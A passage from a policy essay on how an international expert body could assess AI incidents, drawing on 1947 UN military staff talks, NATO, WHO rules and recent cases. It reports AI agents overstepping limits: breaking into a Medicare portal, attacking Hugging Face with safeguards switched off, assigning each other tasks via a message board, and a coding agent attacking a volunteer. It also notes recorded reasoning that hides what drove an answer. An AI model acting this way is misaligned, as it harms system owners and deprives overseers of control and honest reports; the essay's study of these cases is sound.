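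This condition is the clearest sign in the report that the members were negotiating. An expert who believes a statement has no reason to withhold agreement because colleagues reject a different statement, whereas a negotiator can trade agreement for concessions. The Soviet officers could fairly reply that the total and the shares were connected, since a large force would be harder for the weaker powers to match. But an AI incident body made up of government delegates would face the same tactic on questions of fact. For example, State A's delegate might accept that the agent entered the network at 01:40 only if State B's delegate accepted that the company had not been negligent.

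### Who has to ask for a vote

A dispute over withdrawal shows how much can depend on a default. Under article 20, the four wanted the troops to return "as soon as possible" after an operation to their agreed locations, on dates set by the Security Council. The Soviet Union wanted them back on their own territory within 30 to 90 days, unless the Security Council decided otherwise.

Gromyko explained why this mattered in a long speech on 6 June, printed in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and thirty-ninth meeting* (1947). Both texts allowed the Council to keep the troops abroad or bring them home, but a veto would have opposite effects. If the Council had to vote to bring the troops home, any permanent member could keep them abroad with a veto. The Soviet text instead required a vote to let them stay, so any permanent member could use its veto to send them home.

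Whether foreign troops should stay or leave when the great powers disagree is a political question that military knowledge could not settle. The officers could say how long it takes to ship a division across an ocean, and they might well have agreed on the answer. They faced the political question as well because the Security Council had not decided it first.

### The estimates and the end of the debate

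In June 1947 the Security Council first provisionally adopted the articles that the officers had agreed on, some with small amendments. It then moved to article 11 and could not agree. On 25 June it asked the committee for a provisional estimate of the forces required, perhaps hoping that numbers would make the argument about principle less important. The committee replied on 30 June.

Historians usually quote the following figures for four of the five delegations. They refer to the whole UN force, not to what each country would contribute.

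| Delegation | Ground divisions | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 3,800 |
| France | 16 | 1,275 |
| Soviet Union | 12 | 1,200 |
| United Kingdom | 8 to 12 | 1,200 |

The American planners wanted more than three times as many aircraft as the Soviet or British planners. The American estimate also included six aircraft carriers, while the Soviet estimate included none. The British figures are close to the Soviet ones, so the table shows an unusually high American estimate, at least for aircraft, rather than a contest between the superpowers.

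The numbers differed partly because the delegations were planning for different enemies. Deterring a great power would take a far larger force than stopping a small country from invading its neighbour. Muniz had already pointed out that the veto ruled out using the force against a permanent member. If he was right, 3,800 aircraft were hard to justify. Gromyko argued that relatively small forces would be enough because Germany and Japan had been beaten and the General Assembly had just called for a general reduction of armaments.

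The committee took more than fourteen months to produce its incomplete list of principles, but it delivered the estimates in five days. When the Security Council asked on 30 June what "initially" meant in articles 10 and 11, it had an answer by 7 July. The officers also supplied an agreed explanation of article 18 within six days, and the Security Council attached a paragraph of it to the text. They could evidently do staff work quickly when asked a narrow question. The estimates also came quickly because each delegation could submit its own numbers.

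The Security Council never agreed on article 11 and did not go on to the other disputed articles. It adjourned the discussion on 15 July 1947 and did not return to it, though the item stayed on its list of current business. In the summer of 1948 the officers on the Military Staff Committee reported that they could make no further progress. In 1950 the General Assembly recommended that the Council put Article 43 into effect and get the committee working properly, but the Council did not take up the recommendation. When the Council backed a war in Korea that year, it asked the United States to appoint the commander, and the committee had no part in the campaign. No country has ever signed an agreement under Article 43.

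### The American and Soviet accounts

The two governments agreed that the committee had been too slow but explained the delay differently. Herschel Johnson, the deputy US representative, opened the debate on 4 June. In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and thirty-eighth meeting* (1947), he said the United States was disappointed by the pace and supported the majority position wherever the officers had failed to agree. By his account, most members had found sensible answers and a minority had caused the delay.

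Johnson based his case on the last war. The Allies had learned that they could combine their forces, that it was much easier to stop an aggressor early than after he had taken what he wanted, and that a large force could not reach the enemy without bases nearby. In the Pacific, the Americans sometimes lacked suitable bases on land and had to build floating ones. Johnson therefore wanted UN members to make a network of bases available. Some countries already kept troops in many parts of the world, which he considered a natural advantage, and he saw no reason to give that up by artificially limiting where the contingents could be.

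Gromyko objected that foreign troops in the same network might never leave. The Charter, he pointed out, mentions forces, assistance, facilities and rights of passage, but not bases. He argued that foreign troops would put pressure on their host governments, that small countries would suffer most, and that some foreign soldiers had already stayed for decades as "uninvited guests". He blamed the delay on the delegations that had "systematically submitted" proposals incompatible with the Charter.

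Both accounts are partly self-serving. Johnson's natural advantage belonged mainly to the United States and Britain, which had bases around the world in 1947. Gromyko's concern for small countries was less convincing because the Soviet army was spread across eastern Europe. Neither account explains the five disputed articles on which the Soviet Union was not alone. France may have wanted its troops back in an emergency because it was already fighting in Indochina, and China was in the middle of a civil war. These were also national interests, but they had little to do with the quarrel between Washington and Moscow.

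Australia's representative, Colonel William Hodgson, gave a third account, which blamed the committee's procedure rather than either of them. According to the UN Security Council's record, he said that nobody outside could tell which delegation had caused the delay, because the officers had met in secret for over a year. The communiqués revealed little except that the officers disagreed. Elected members of the Council could not even attend as observers. The committee's secretariat consisted entirely of nationals of the five powers, so it had no staff whose job was to serve the Council as a whole.

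### Testing the explanations

Hodgson mainly objected to the unanimity rule, which the officers on the Military Staff Committee had adopted themselves. The Charter requires the permanent members to concur in important decisions of the Security Council, but it contains no such rule for the Committee. Hodgson thought the rule made no sense for a body that only gave advice, and he proposed a majority recommendation with a minority report attached.

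The published texts show that Hodgson was right to blame the unanimity rule for the committee's failure to finish its job. On each of the 14 disputed articles, at least three of the five delegations took the same position, even if that position was to reject a proposed text. Under a majority rule, the committee would have given the Security Council a complete report by April 1947, and possibly much earlier.

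But it would not have given the Security Council an army. The Soviet Union could have vetoed the report when it reached the Council. Muniz noted that even without the veto, a great power could refuse to take part in a force it disliked. Each signatory also had to ratify its Article 43 agreement through its own process, and the committee's voting rule could not make the Soviet Union sign or the US Senate ratify.

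The second possible cause is the use of instructed delegates. The best evidence for this is that the debate changed little when it moved from the officers to the diplomats. Gromyko defended the Soviet texts one by one, and Johnson endorsed the majority texts as a block. If the officers had been giving their own professional opinions, we would expect at least one government to disagree with its officers on some point. The five governments already sat on the Security Council and could state their positions there. The Council needed to know what a given operation would require and which of the rival plans would work, and the committee told it very little about either.

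Yet a committee of independent generals would also have struggled. They could have told the Security Council that equal contributions would produce a weak air force, but not how much American predominance the Soviet Union ought to tolerate. They might have answered the military questions and handed back the political ones, which would have been more useful than what happened but would not have produced an agreement between the governments.

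Unsettled political aims explain more of the deadlock. The Security Council had asked its experts how to organise a force before deciding whom the force might have to fight. Hodgson, who was otherwise keen to blame procedure, said that any military plan should begin by defining the task. The report had only two principles on this, one allowing the force to keep or restore peace and one forbidding uses that conflicted with the Charter. It gave neither the force's total strength nor the size of any country's contribution. He argued that neither the Security Council, the committee nor any government could plan in detail until someone defined the tasks.

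The Cold War was also starting while the officers talked. Two weeks before the committee first met, Iran had accused the Soviet Union of interfering in its affairs. In March 1947, President Truman promised to support countries that resisted communist pressure. George Marshall proposed his plan for European recovery on 5 June, the day before Gromyko's speech, and the Soviet Union had rejected it by early July. By the time the Security Council adjourned its discussion, neither side had much reason to help the other place troops abroad.

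The same officers agreed on 25 articles in April 1947, which hostility alone does not explain. But most of these articles restated the Charter, postponed a decision or left each country in charge of its own troops, so the delegations conceded little by agreeing. Where a text might have changed the balance of power, they held to their governments' positions. On this evidence, the political conflict probably caused the deadlock, while the unanimity rule and the governments' instructions determined its form. The Security Council received rival texts and no usable advice, even on points where the officers had the expertise to give some.

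### The League's two commissions

The League of Nations is a better test of the effect of membership, because it had two different kinds of body working on the same subject at the same time. In 1920 its Council set up the Permanent Advisory Commission, which the League's Covenant had provided for, to advise it on military, naval and air questions. Each government on the Council sent an army officer, a naval officer and an airman, who followed the positions of their general staffs.

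The League's members had promised to reduce their armaments, but the officers advised that it was too early to start. This was unsurprising because governments that had not decided to make any cuts were asking them to recommend cuts to the forces in which they served. The League's Assembly, where all the members sat, wanted a bolder approach. At its request, the Council created a Temporary Mixed Commission in 1921.

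The commission was called "mixed" because its members included former ministers, economists, and representatives of employers and workers, along with six officers from the permanent commission. They served in a personal capacity, which left them free to make bold proposals. In 1922 Lord Esher, a British member, proposed limiting peacetime armies to units of 30,000 men, with a different number of units for each country. But independent experts can still overlook important facts, and Esher's plan was much too simple. It counted soldiers but ignored trained reserves, weapons and industry, which all matter in a long war.

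Lord Robert Cecil, another British member, then proposed a more serious plan. He argued that countries would not disarm unless others promised to help them if they were attacked. In 1923 the commission turned this idea into a draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance, which tied the promise of help to a reduction in armaments. In two years the commission had given the League a complete text on a problem that the officers had thought it premature to address.

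The governments then refused to adopt the draft. Britain rejected it in July 1924, although Cecil, a British statesman, had done more than anyone to produce it. The commission ended the same year, and later preparations for disarmament went back to government delegates. Because Cecil was independent, he could write a draft his government had not approved, but his signature did not commit that government to anything.

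Independent members are probably somewhat more likely than government delegates to produce texts rather than delay, but comparing the League's two commissions cannot isolate the effect of instructions because the commissions also differed in other ways. The Mixed Commission had a wider range of professions and a brief to consider political and economic questions, while the officers had a narrower military role. A commission of independent generals might have been just as cautious as the officers, and one of instructed economists might have been more inventive.

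### NATO's Military Committee

NATO's Military Committee looks much like the UN's, but it has worked for over seventy years. Its members are the allied countries' chiefs of defence, whose permanent representatives meet in Brussels between the chiefs' sessions. The committee advises the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body. Its members take instructions from their capitals and decide by consensus.

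The committee first met in October 1949. By January 1950 the allies had approved a strategic concept for defending the North Atlantic area, which set out what each kind of force was for. Denmark objected to an explicit reference to the atomic bomb, so the allies replaced it with wording about using all types of weapons, without exception. The new wording still covered the atomic bomb, but the Danish government accepted it.

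As with article 11, a delegation objected to a text that the others accepted, and any delegation could block the result. But the Danes wanted a text they could defend at home, and the other allies wanted to keep the Danes. They all knew which country the plan was meant to deter. The officers on the UN committee, by contrast, had no common opponent after 1945, and some suspected they were planning to fight each other.

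The allies shared a purpose but still did not do everything they had agreed to do. At Lisbon in 1952 they adopted a goal of 96 divisions, counting reserves, and never came close to it. They did not always reach consensus either. In early 2003, France, Germany and Belgium held up a request for military plans to protect Turkey if there was a war with Iraq, because they feared that planning would signal that the alliance had accepted the war. Even among allies, delegates can be unable to answer a military question when their governments disagree about how the answer will be used.

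NATO's committee also differs from the UN's in its chair and staff. Its chair serves for three years and, once elected, works for the alliance as a whole. An international military staff prepares the papers, and its officers are supposed to serve the common interest, although their own countries supply them. The UN committee had a new chair each month and a secretariat drawn from the five powers. It is hard to say how much these differences mattered. A chair with a three-year term and a good staff might have found wording to settle some of the smaller disputes of 1947, such as the titles and number of the commanders, but it is difficult to imagine him settling the dispute over bases that way.

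### Choosing members for an AI incident body

NATO's experience shows that instructed delegates working by consensus do not always deadlock. The League's experience suggests that independence helps a body produce a clear text but does not make governments accept it. Three cases are too few to support many further conclusions, particularly when they all differ in politics, staff and task.

The task matters most for an AI incident. In 1947 the officers of the Military Staff Committee were bargaining over what their countries would owe in the future, such as how many aircraft China should contribute, and those questions had no correct answer. Whether a person ordered the agent to enter State B's network is a question of fact, even if nobody can prove the answer. Delegates might therefore agree more easily about an incident than the committee did about an army, especially on small points such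 as a timestamp.

The delegates would still think about how the answer could be used. State A's delegate can protect his government without lying, by asking for more evidence, insisting on a softer word, or making his agreement conditional on something else, as the Soviet officers did with articles 7 and 8. Each of these moves looks respectable by itself, and under a unanimity rule any one of them can stop the report.

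A better arrangement would divide the work between the two kinds of member. Independent experts would write the assessment and take responsibility for it. Officers from the affected countries would supply records, explain how their systems worked and comment on the draft, but could not block it. The International AI Safety Report already has a version of this, and the Temporary Mixed Commission had a rougher one, with six officers sitting among its civilians.

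However, under this plan State B's army may not hand over its records to a body in which its officer has no vote. Letting governments nominate the independent members too, without the power to instruct or remove them, would partly solve this, because State B would know that somebody it trusted had read the draft. But rules alone do not make a nominee independent. A serving officer who sits in a personal capacity goes back to the people who decide his promotion, and an engineer on leave from an AI company goes back to the company. For the most sensitive cases, retired officers and academics with secure jobs would be safer choices, though the officers' knowledge of current systems will be out of date and the academics may never have had access to a military network.

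## How an incident reaches the experts, and how fast they must answer

A council's experts can do nothing until somebody brings them an incident. Getting from an incident to a first assessment takes five steps. Somebody has to detect the problem and then report it to an office that can act. Officials there compare the report with the escalation criteria and, if it meets them, refer the incident to the experts. The experts then give a first assessment.

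In the invented incident, State B would report within hours that an intruder had logged in with a valid password. The company in State A might notice nothing, since its agent was looking for cheaper routes and may have found one. Even if its engineers read the logs and reported that the agent had strayed from its task, neither report would look like a serious AI incident until someone connected them. The Future Society reports that AI incidents now come to light mostly through journalism, social media and lawsuits, which would be far too slow here.

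### Eight criteria

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for escalating an incident, chosen from 27 candidate features drawn from AI law and from the rules for fields such as health, finance and aviation. An assessor works through the criteria in order and classifies the incident as "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if other governments should know about it or may need help, or "discard" if it needs no international response.

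The table applies the criteria to the freight agent on the first morning.

| Criterion | What the assessor asks | The freight agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Was an AI system a cause, and how sure is the assessor? | State B can see only a valid password |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this field, such as military uses? | Unclear: a civilian agent in an army's supply network |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did an AI system help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Did someone copy out a model's weights, the numbers that make it work? Did the developer lose control? | Probably, if the company reports what happened |
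| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | State B cannot know |
| 5. Harm | Is the harm of a recognised type, and is it at least "severe"? | Open to dispute |
| 6. Cross-border spread | Does containing it require several countries? | Yes, because only the company can withdraw the agent |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Probably not |
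| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted failure reveal a weakness that others share? | Possibly, for the company's other customers |

Whether the incident is escalated depends largely on the first row. If the company reports that its agent did this, the incident can go straight to escalation under the third criterion. Without that report, an assessor might discard it under the first.

Gomez and colleagues left intent out of the criteria. They reasoned that assessors can rarely establish it early and do not need it to decide whether to escalate. They compared this to international health rules, which apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. This was a good choice, because if a referral had to wait until intent was established, it might never reach the experts who could establish it.

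### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking what evidence would have been available at different times. Five of the incidents escalated. In one, hackers linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage. In another, users of the chatbot Grok had made sexualised deepfakes at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. The other three were psychological harm to chatbot users, a set of influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence, and a network of websites that planted Russian disinformation in the material chatbots learn from.

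Two incidents produced alerts. In one, researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 1.5 million authentication tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project.

The assessors discarded the remaining three incidents. Nobody had confirmed that AI played any part in an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. OpenAI had allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, but AI was a possible way to spot the danger and did not cause it. The assessors ruled the Israeli military's reported use of two AI systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to identify targets out of scope, so they never considered how much harm the systems had done. The framework proposes no exclusions of its own, but it adopts those in existing regulation,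 and many AI rules leave out military uses. A council that wanted advice on military incidents would have to rewrite the scope criterion.

These results illustrate how the criteria work but are weak evidence that they work well. Gomez and colleagues wrote the framework, chose the incidents and did the scoring, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently. They escalated the deepfake and chatbot cases on severity after grouping many small harms together. Yet neither case reached "severe", level 4 on the scale, in any single category by the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for adding those scores up. A stricter assessor could have issued alerts instead, and there is no agreed set of right answers to check either verdict against.

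### Missing data and definitions

Gomez and colleagues describe three layers: data on what happened, definitions of incidents and harms, and the trigger criteria, which depend on the first two. A well-written trigger does not help if the data or the definitions are missing.

For example, California's SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may see the theft but not what the thieves do with the model, and the victims see the damage but do not know which model caused it, so neither has all the evidence that the rule requires. Sharing data between developers would help in some cases but not all. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues think that even complete data from every AI company would not have revealed the pattern.

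Definitions can be too vague or too demanding. The EU's AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health" but doesn't tell developers how to measure seriousness. SB 53 sets exact thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but a stalled supply network would fall well below them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms, uses several moderate thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients and disruption lasting more than 24 hours. If the dispatch network belonged to a bank, a two-day failure would meet the duration threshold.

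Some harms are ongoing rather than single events. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This problem has no start date and is always crossing borders, so a trigger designed for events would fire constantly or not at all. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes in the rate instead, as banks do with fraud losses. This makes sense, but it would need agreed categories and years of data, most of which belongs to the developers.

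### Triggers that need no proof of harm

Gomez and colleagues modelled their third criterion on WHO's International Health Regulations. An annex to the regulations lists four diseases that a country must always report: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. The country must report even a single case in which the patient recovers and infects nobody. It must report most other events if at least two of four conditions are met: the impact is serious, the event is unusual, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to limits on travel or trade.

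Reporting a single case of smallpox does little harm compared with waiting for a second case. Gomez and colleagues would apply the same reasoning to AI when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the danger and its results. A stolen model that helps people make weapons could meet all three conditions before anyone is hurt.

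The comparison is weaker on diagnosis, because a laboratory can confirm smallpox but no equivalent test exists for "loss of developer control". If an agent ignored its limits during an internal trial but the developer could still switch it off, two competent engineers might disagree about whether control was lost. An observable trigger, such as an agent entering someone else's computer system without authorisation, would be easier to apply. It would catch some trivial cases, but the experts could close those quickly.

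### Who may start the process

The affected state has the strongest reason to ask for help, and under Article 35 of the UN Charter it can already bring a dispute to the Security Council. But it can report only what it can detect. A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation, and the Soviet Union admitted the accident that evening. The radiation showed what kind of accident it was, and the wind helped to show where it had come from. A leaked password gives State B much less evidence. State B might also exaggerate its suspicions to get a look inside a rival's leading company.

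The developer is often the first to see the cause, but reporting it exposes the company to lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and bad publicity. The Future Society's experts found no perfect incentive for reporting. Punishment discourages disclosure, compulsory reports can become a formality, and companies that report voluntarily tend to leave out the serious cases. The experts favoured compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses.

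Legal duties to report AI incidents are patchy. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 sets no deadline. China's government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share that power, and many of the best technical people work in institutes that cannot demand access to a company's logs. Lee and Hedlin conclude that the companies do not currently supply the information that the US–China channel would need.

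The Council could also refer an incident itself, but a permanent member might try to veto the referral. The Charter does not allow a veto on procedural questions, and the members have disagreed about whether opening an inquiry is procedural. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a subcommittee to hear evidence about the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. In 1959 the Council's president ruled that creating a subcommittee on Laos was procedural, and the subcommittee went ahead despite a Soviet vote against it. An expert body should not depend on which precedent a future president follows.

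The experts could be allowed to open cases themselves, as the EU panel can with its qualified alerts. WHO gained a similar freedom after SARS. The disease appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report it to WHO until February 2003. The rules then required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China was not breaking them. The revised regulations lengthened that list and also let WHO act on unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them. But experts who choose their own AI cases can look like prosecutors, especially if most of the cases involve one country's companies.

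Each of these starting points fails in a different situation, so a body should probably accept all of them. Anyone who refers an incident could be entitled to a first assessment based on the evidence they supply. Demands for another government's or company's records would come later and need a stronger case, so State B would gain little from a frivolous complaint.

### The Medicare portal

A 2026 incident in Australia shows how long these steps can take. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and ministers described the impact as minor. In November, the government published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from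 them.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, inform the country's cyber intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
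| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the case | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the delay before OpenAI's notice as 84 days, counting from 18 June, which was still the date in California.

The longest delay was the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the intrusion. Its staff found it while searching through billions of past agent runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Only better monitoring would have shortened that delay, since a legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not yet have been running.

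A deadline would have helped with the next 29 days. OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating and then send a detailed account, but it later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). On 16 September the company published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six other cases. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that incidents affecting third parties go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track". Delaying publication is reasonable because it could draw attackers to an unfixed weakness, but the victim needs to know at once to fix it.

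The last nine days were the government's responsibility. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They then had to confirm that the claim was true, with a weekend in between. They marked the incident as low impact, which was fair given the data, but the rating gave nobody a reason to hurry. No escalation rule sent the case to the country's AI specialists at the AI Safety Institute. They heard about it only after someone in the minister's office asked whether the institute had been involved, and suggested that officials contact it because people would later ask when they had.

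In November, the government accepted the 18 recommendations from its review. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review set neither a rule nor a start date, although some press accounts treated the recommendation as a new duty. Companies that report on time may get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The industry may not resist much. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament they would welcome a duty to report intrusions by their agents.

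### The bubble at Three Mile Island

Experts who answer quickly can also be wrong. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. Hydrogen collected at the top of the reactor vessel, and by 31 March staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) feared that it might explode.

Hydrogen cannot burn without oxygen, but radiation splits water into both gases. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC engineer, and his colleagues calculated that within days the bubble might contain enough oxygen to ignite. Victor Stello, another senior NRC engineer, was at the plant and thought they had made a basic mistake. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains extra dissolved hydrogen, which combines with any free oxygen to form water, so oxygen could not build up in the bubble.

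That evening the Associated Press reported that the bubble might become explosive, which frightened people nearby. Mattson and Stello were still arguing on Sunday, when President Jimmy Carter arrived to visit the plant. By the end of the afternoon, outside specialists had checked the chemistry and Stello had won the argument. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later concluded that the fear had been groundless and that the NRC had made no effort to tell the public about its error.

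Mattson's caution was reasonable, because ignoring a real risk of explosion could have killed many people. But his group did not know a piece of chemistry that reactor manufacturers and the navy's laboratories knew. An AI body could make a similar mistake if it assumed, for example, that the freight agent stopped acting when its session ended. If the first assessment states that assumption, an engineer who knows the product can correct it the same day.

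### First, interim and final findings

Many industries deal with incomplete evidence by reporting in stages. Under DORA, a bank must send a first notification of a major incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller report within another 72 hours, and a final one about a month later. Air accident investigators aim to publish a preliminary report within 30 days and a final report within a year.

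The investigation of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which came down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, shows how a first finding can be useful without assigning blame. In September 2014 the Dutch Safety Board reported that many high-energy objects had hit the aircraft from outside. This finding made a mechanical fault or pilot error very unlikely, but the report did not name a weapon. The final report, in October 2015, identified the weapon as a Buk missile warhead.

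For State B, a first finding within 24 hours could cover whether an AI agent was probably involved, whether it still seemed to be running, and how to contain it. An interim finding a few days later could describe the technical cause and any instructions the experts had found. The experts could leave the question of who was responsible to the final report. The main danger is that leaders will quote the first finding and ignore the later ones, so each new report should begin with what has changed since the last one, including any mistakes it corrects.

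### Rosters and exercises

A 24-hour deadline is realistic only if the experts are already on call. If the body draws them from a roster, as WHO does, their contracts, security clearances and conflicts of interest should be settled before an incident occurs.

Exercises show whether the arrangements work. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends test messages to check that each country's nuclear contact point answers, and runs a full-scale emergency exercise every few years. A single test message might have shown Services Australia that it was reading its security inbox too slowly. The Future Society notes that exercises are compulsory and routine in aviation and nuclear safety, but not yet in AI.

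*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study, offers some evidence about how ready governments are. The study used scenarios involving loss of control, cyberattacks, biological threats and the concentration of power to assess whether a generally competent government could use 13 capabilities, such as containing a deployed model, in time without special preparation. For 12 of the 13, the answer was mostly no. In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 were indispensable, so a government with only half of them might still fail.

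These results are tentative, and Mengesha and colleagues say they do not hold them strongly. They rated only a fifth of the 65 capabilities they had listed, each at most twice, and they did the rating themselves. The study also concerns governments, not international expert bodies, and does not examine what any particular government can do. It does support the modest conclusion that officials should not expect to improvise during an AI crisis, which fits what happened in Australia.

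In the study's ranking, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most of the strategies that Mengesha and colleagues tried. When they counted only actions that would decide the outcome of a crisis, mobilising institutions fell almost to the bottom and containing a deployed model came first. Coordination is therefore useful in many crises, but someone must still be able to stop the agent. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, and checking which contacts at AI companies and allied regulators would take part in a response.

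Exercises should also vary. Influenza headed Britain's list of pandemic risks for years, and the country's plans did not account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios used for national emergency planning in the 2000s involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. An AI body that practised only for runaway agents could be similarly unprepared for a stolen model.

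## What the experts can examine: access, evidence and cause

The freight agent would leave five main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Who would hold it | What it could establish | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity log: the commands the agent ran and the replies it received | The company in State A | What the agent did, and in what order | Gaps, wrong times, or entries that the agent altered |
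| Model version: the weights and settings in use that night | The model's developer, and any firm that adapted it | Which system acted, and whether it would do so again | The developer may have changed or withdrawn the model since |
| Instructions: the customer's request and the company's standing rules | The customer and the company | Whether someone asked for the act | An order may have reached the agent by another route |
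| Recorded reasoning: notes the model writes before it acts | The developer or the company | What the agent was working towards | The notes may leave out what actually drove the act |
| Network traces: logins, addresses and connections | State B and internet providers | How the intruder got in, and from where | A stolen password or a borrowed computer points to a bystander |

The recorded reasoning needs the most care because it is the easiest evidence to read. A line such as "the dispatch tables are blocking the cheaper route" is useful evidence of an aim, but an investigator will be tempted to treat it as a confession. The absence of such a line proves little, because a model's recorded reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its recorded reasoning mentioned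 the hint only about a quarter of the time.

### Four findings that need different proof

An assessment of who was behind an incident can contain four findings: that an AI system acted, that nobody ordered the act, that a named operator was responsible, and that a state was responsible. For chemical attacks in Syria, even the questions of whether chemical weapons were used and who used them went to separate international bodies.

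Investigators can sometimes establish that an AI system acted, but not whose system it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. From more than 17,000 recorded events, the company correctly concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model had powered the agents. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without any. The agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of their safeguards.

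To find that nobody ordered the act, experts need a complete list of everything that could have given the agent an order. OpenAI instructed its agents in writing to attack a test program only through one specified weakness, which is good evidence that no employee ordered the break-in. But the agents had also set up a message board, where they gave each other assignments. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) note in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some agents may have taken these messages as instructions. If State A's intelligence service could post on a board like that, it could direct the freight agent without changing the agent's official instructions.

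OpenAI identified itself as the operator by comparing records with Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The two companies had gathered these records separately, so the match was strong evidence. Other traces led to bystanders, because the agents had worked partly through a computer that someone else rented from Modal, a cloud company. An investigator with only those traces might have accused Modal's customer.

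Responsibility also depends on what people knew. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Staff traced the activity to the same type of test, but the people on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. That decision is very important in judging the company, but it would not appear in an agent's activity log.

The evidence against a state is harder to get. Under principles the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a private company's act counts as the state's if the company was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. An official can give an instruction by telephone, so even perfect computer records could not rule one out.

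A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent harm or warn of it. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. The naval experts it sent to the coast concluded that Albanian lookouts would have seen the minelaying, and in 1949 the court held Albania responsible for not warning the ships. An AI body could look for similar evidence. If State A's regulator had already received complaints about the freight agent entering other people's networks, the Council could discuss the regulator's conduct without proving that anyone gave an order.

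### Who investigated the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had by far the best access. Its staff could search the company's networks, interview colleagues and study how the models had behaved in training. It also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, 37 days after it linked its agents to the attack.

The outside inquiry appeared on the same day. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, ran it jointly. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

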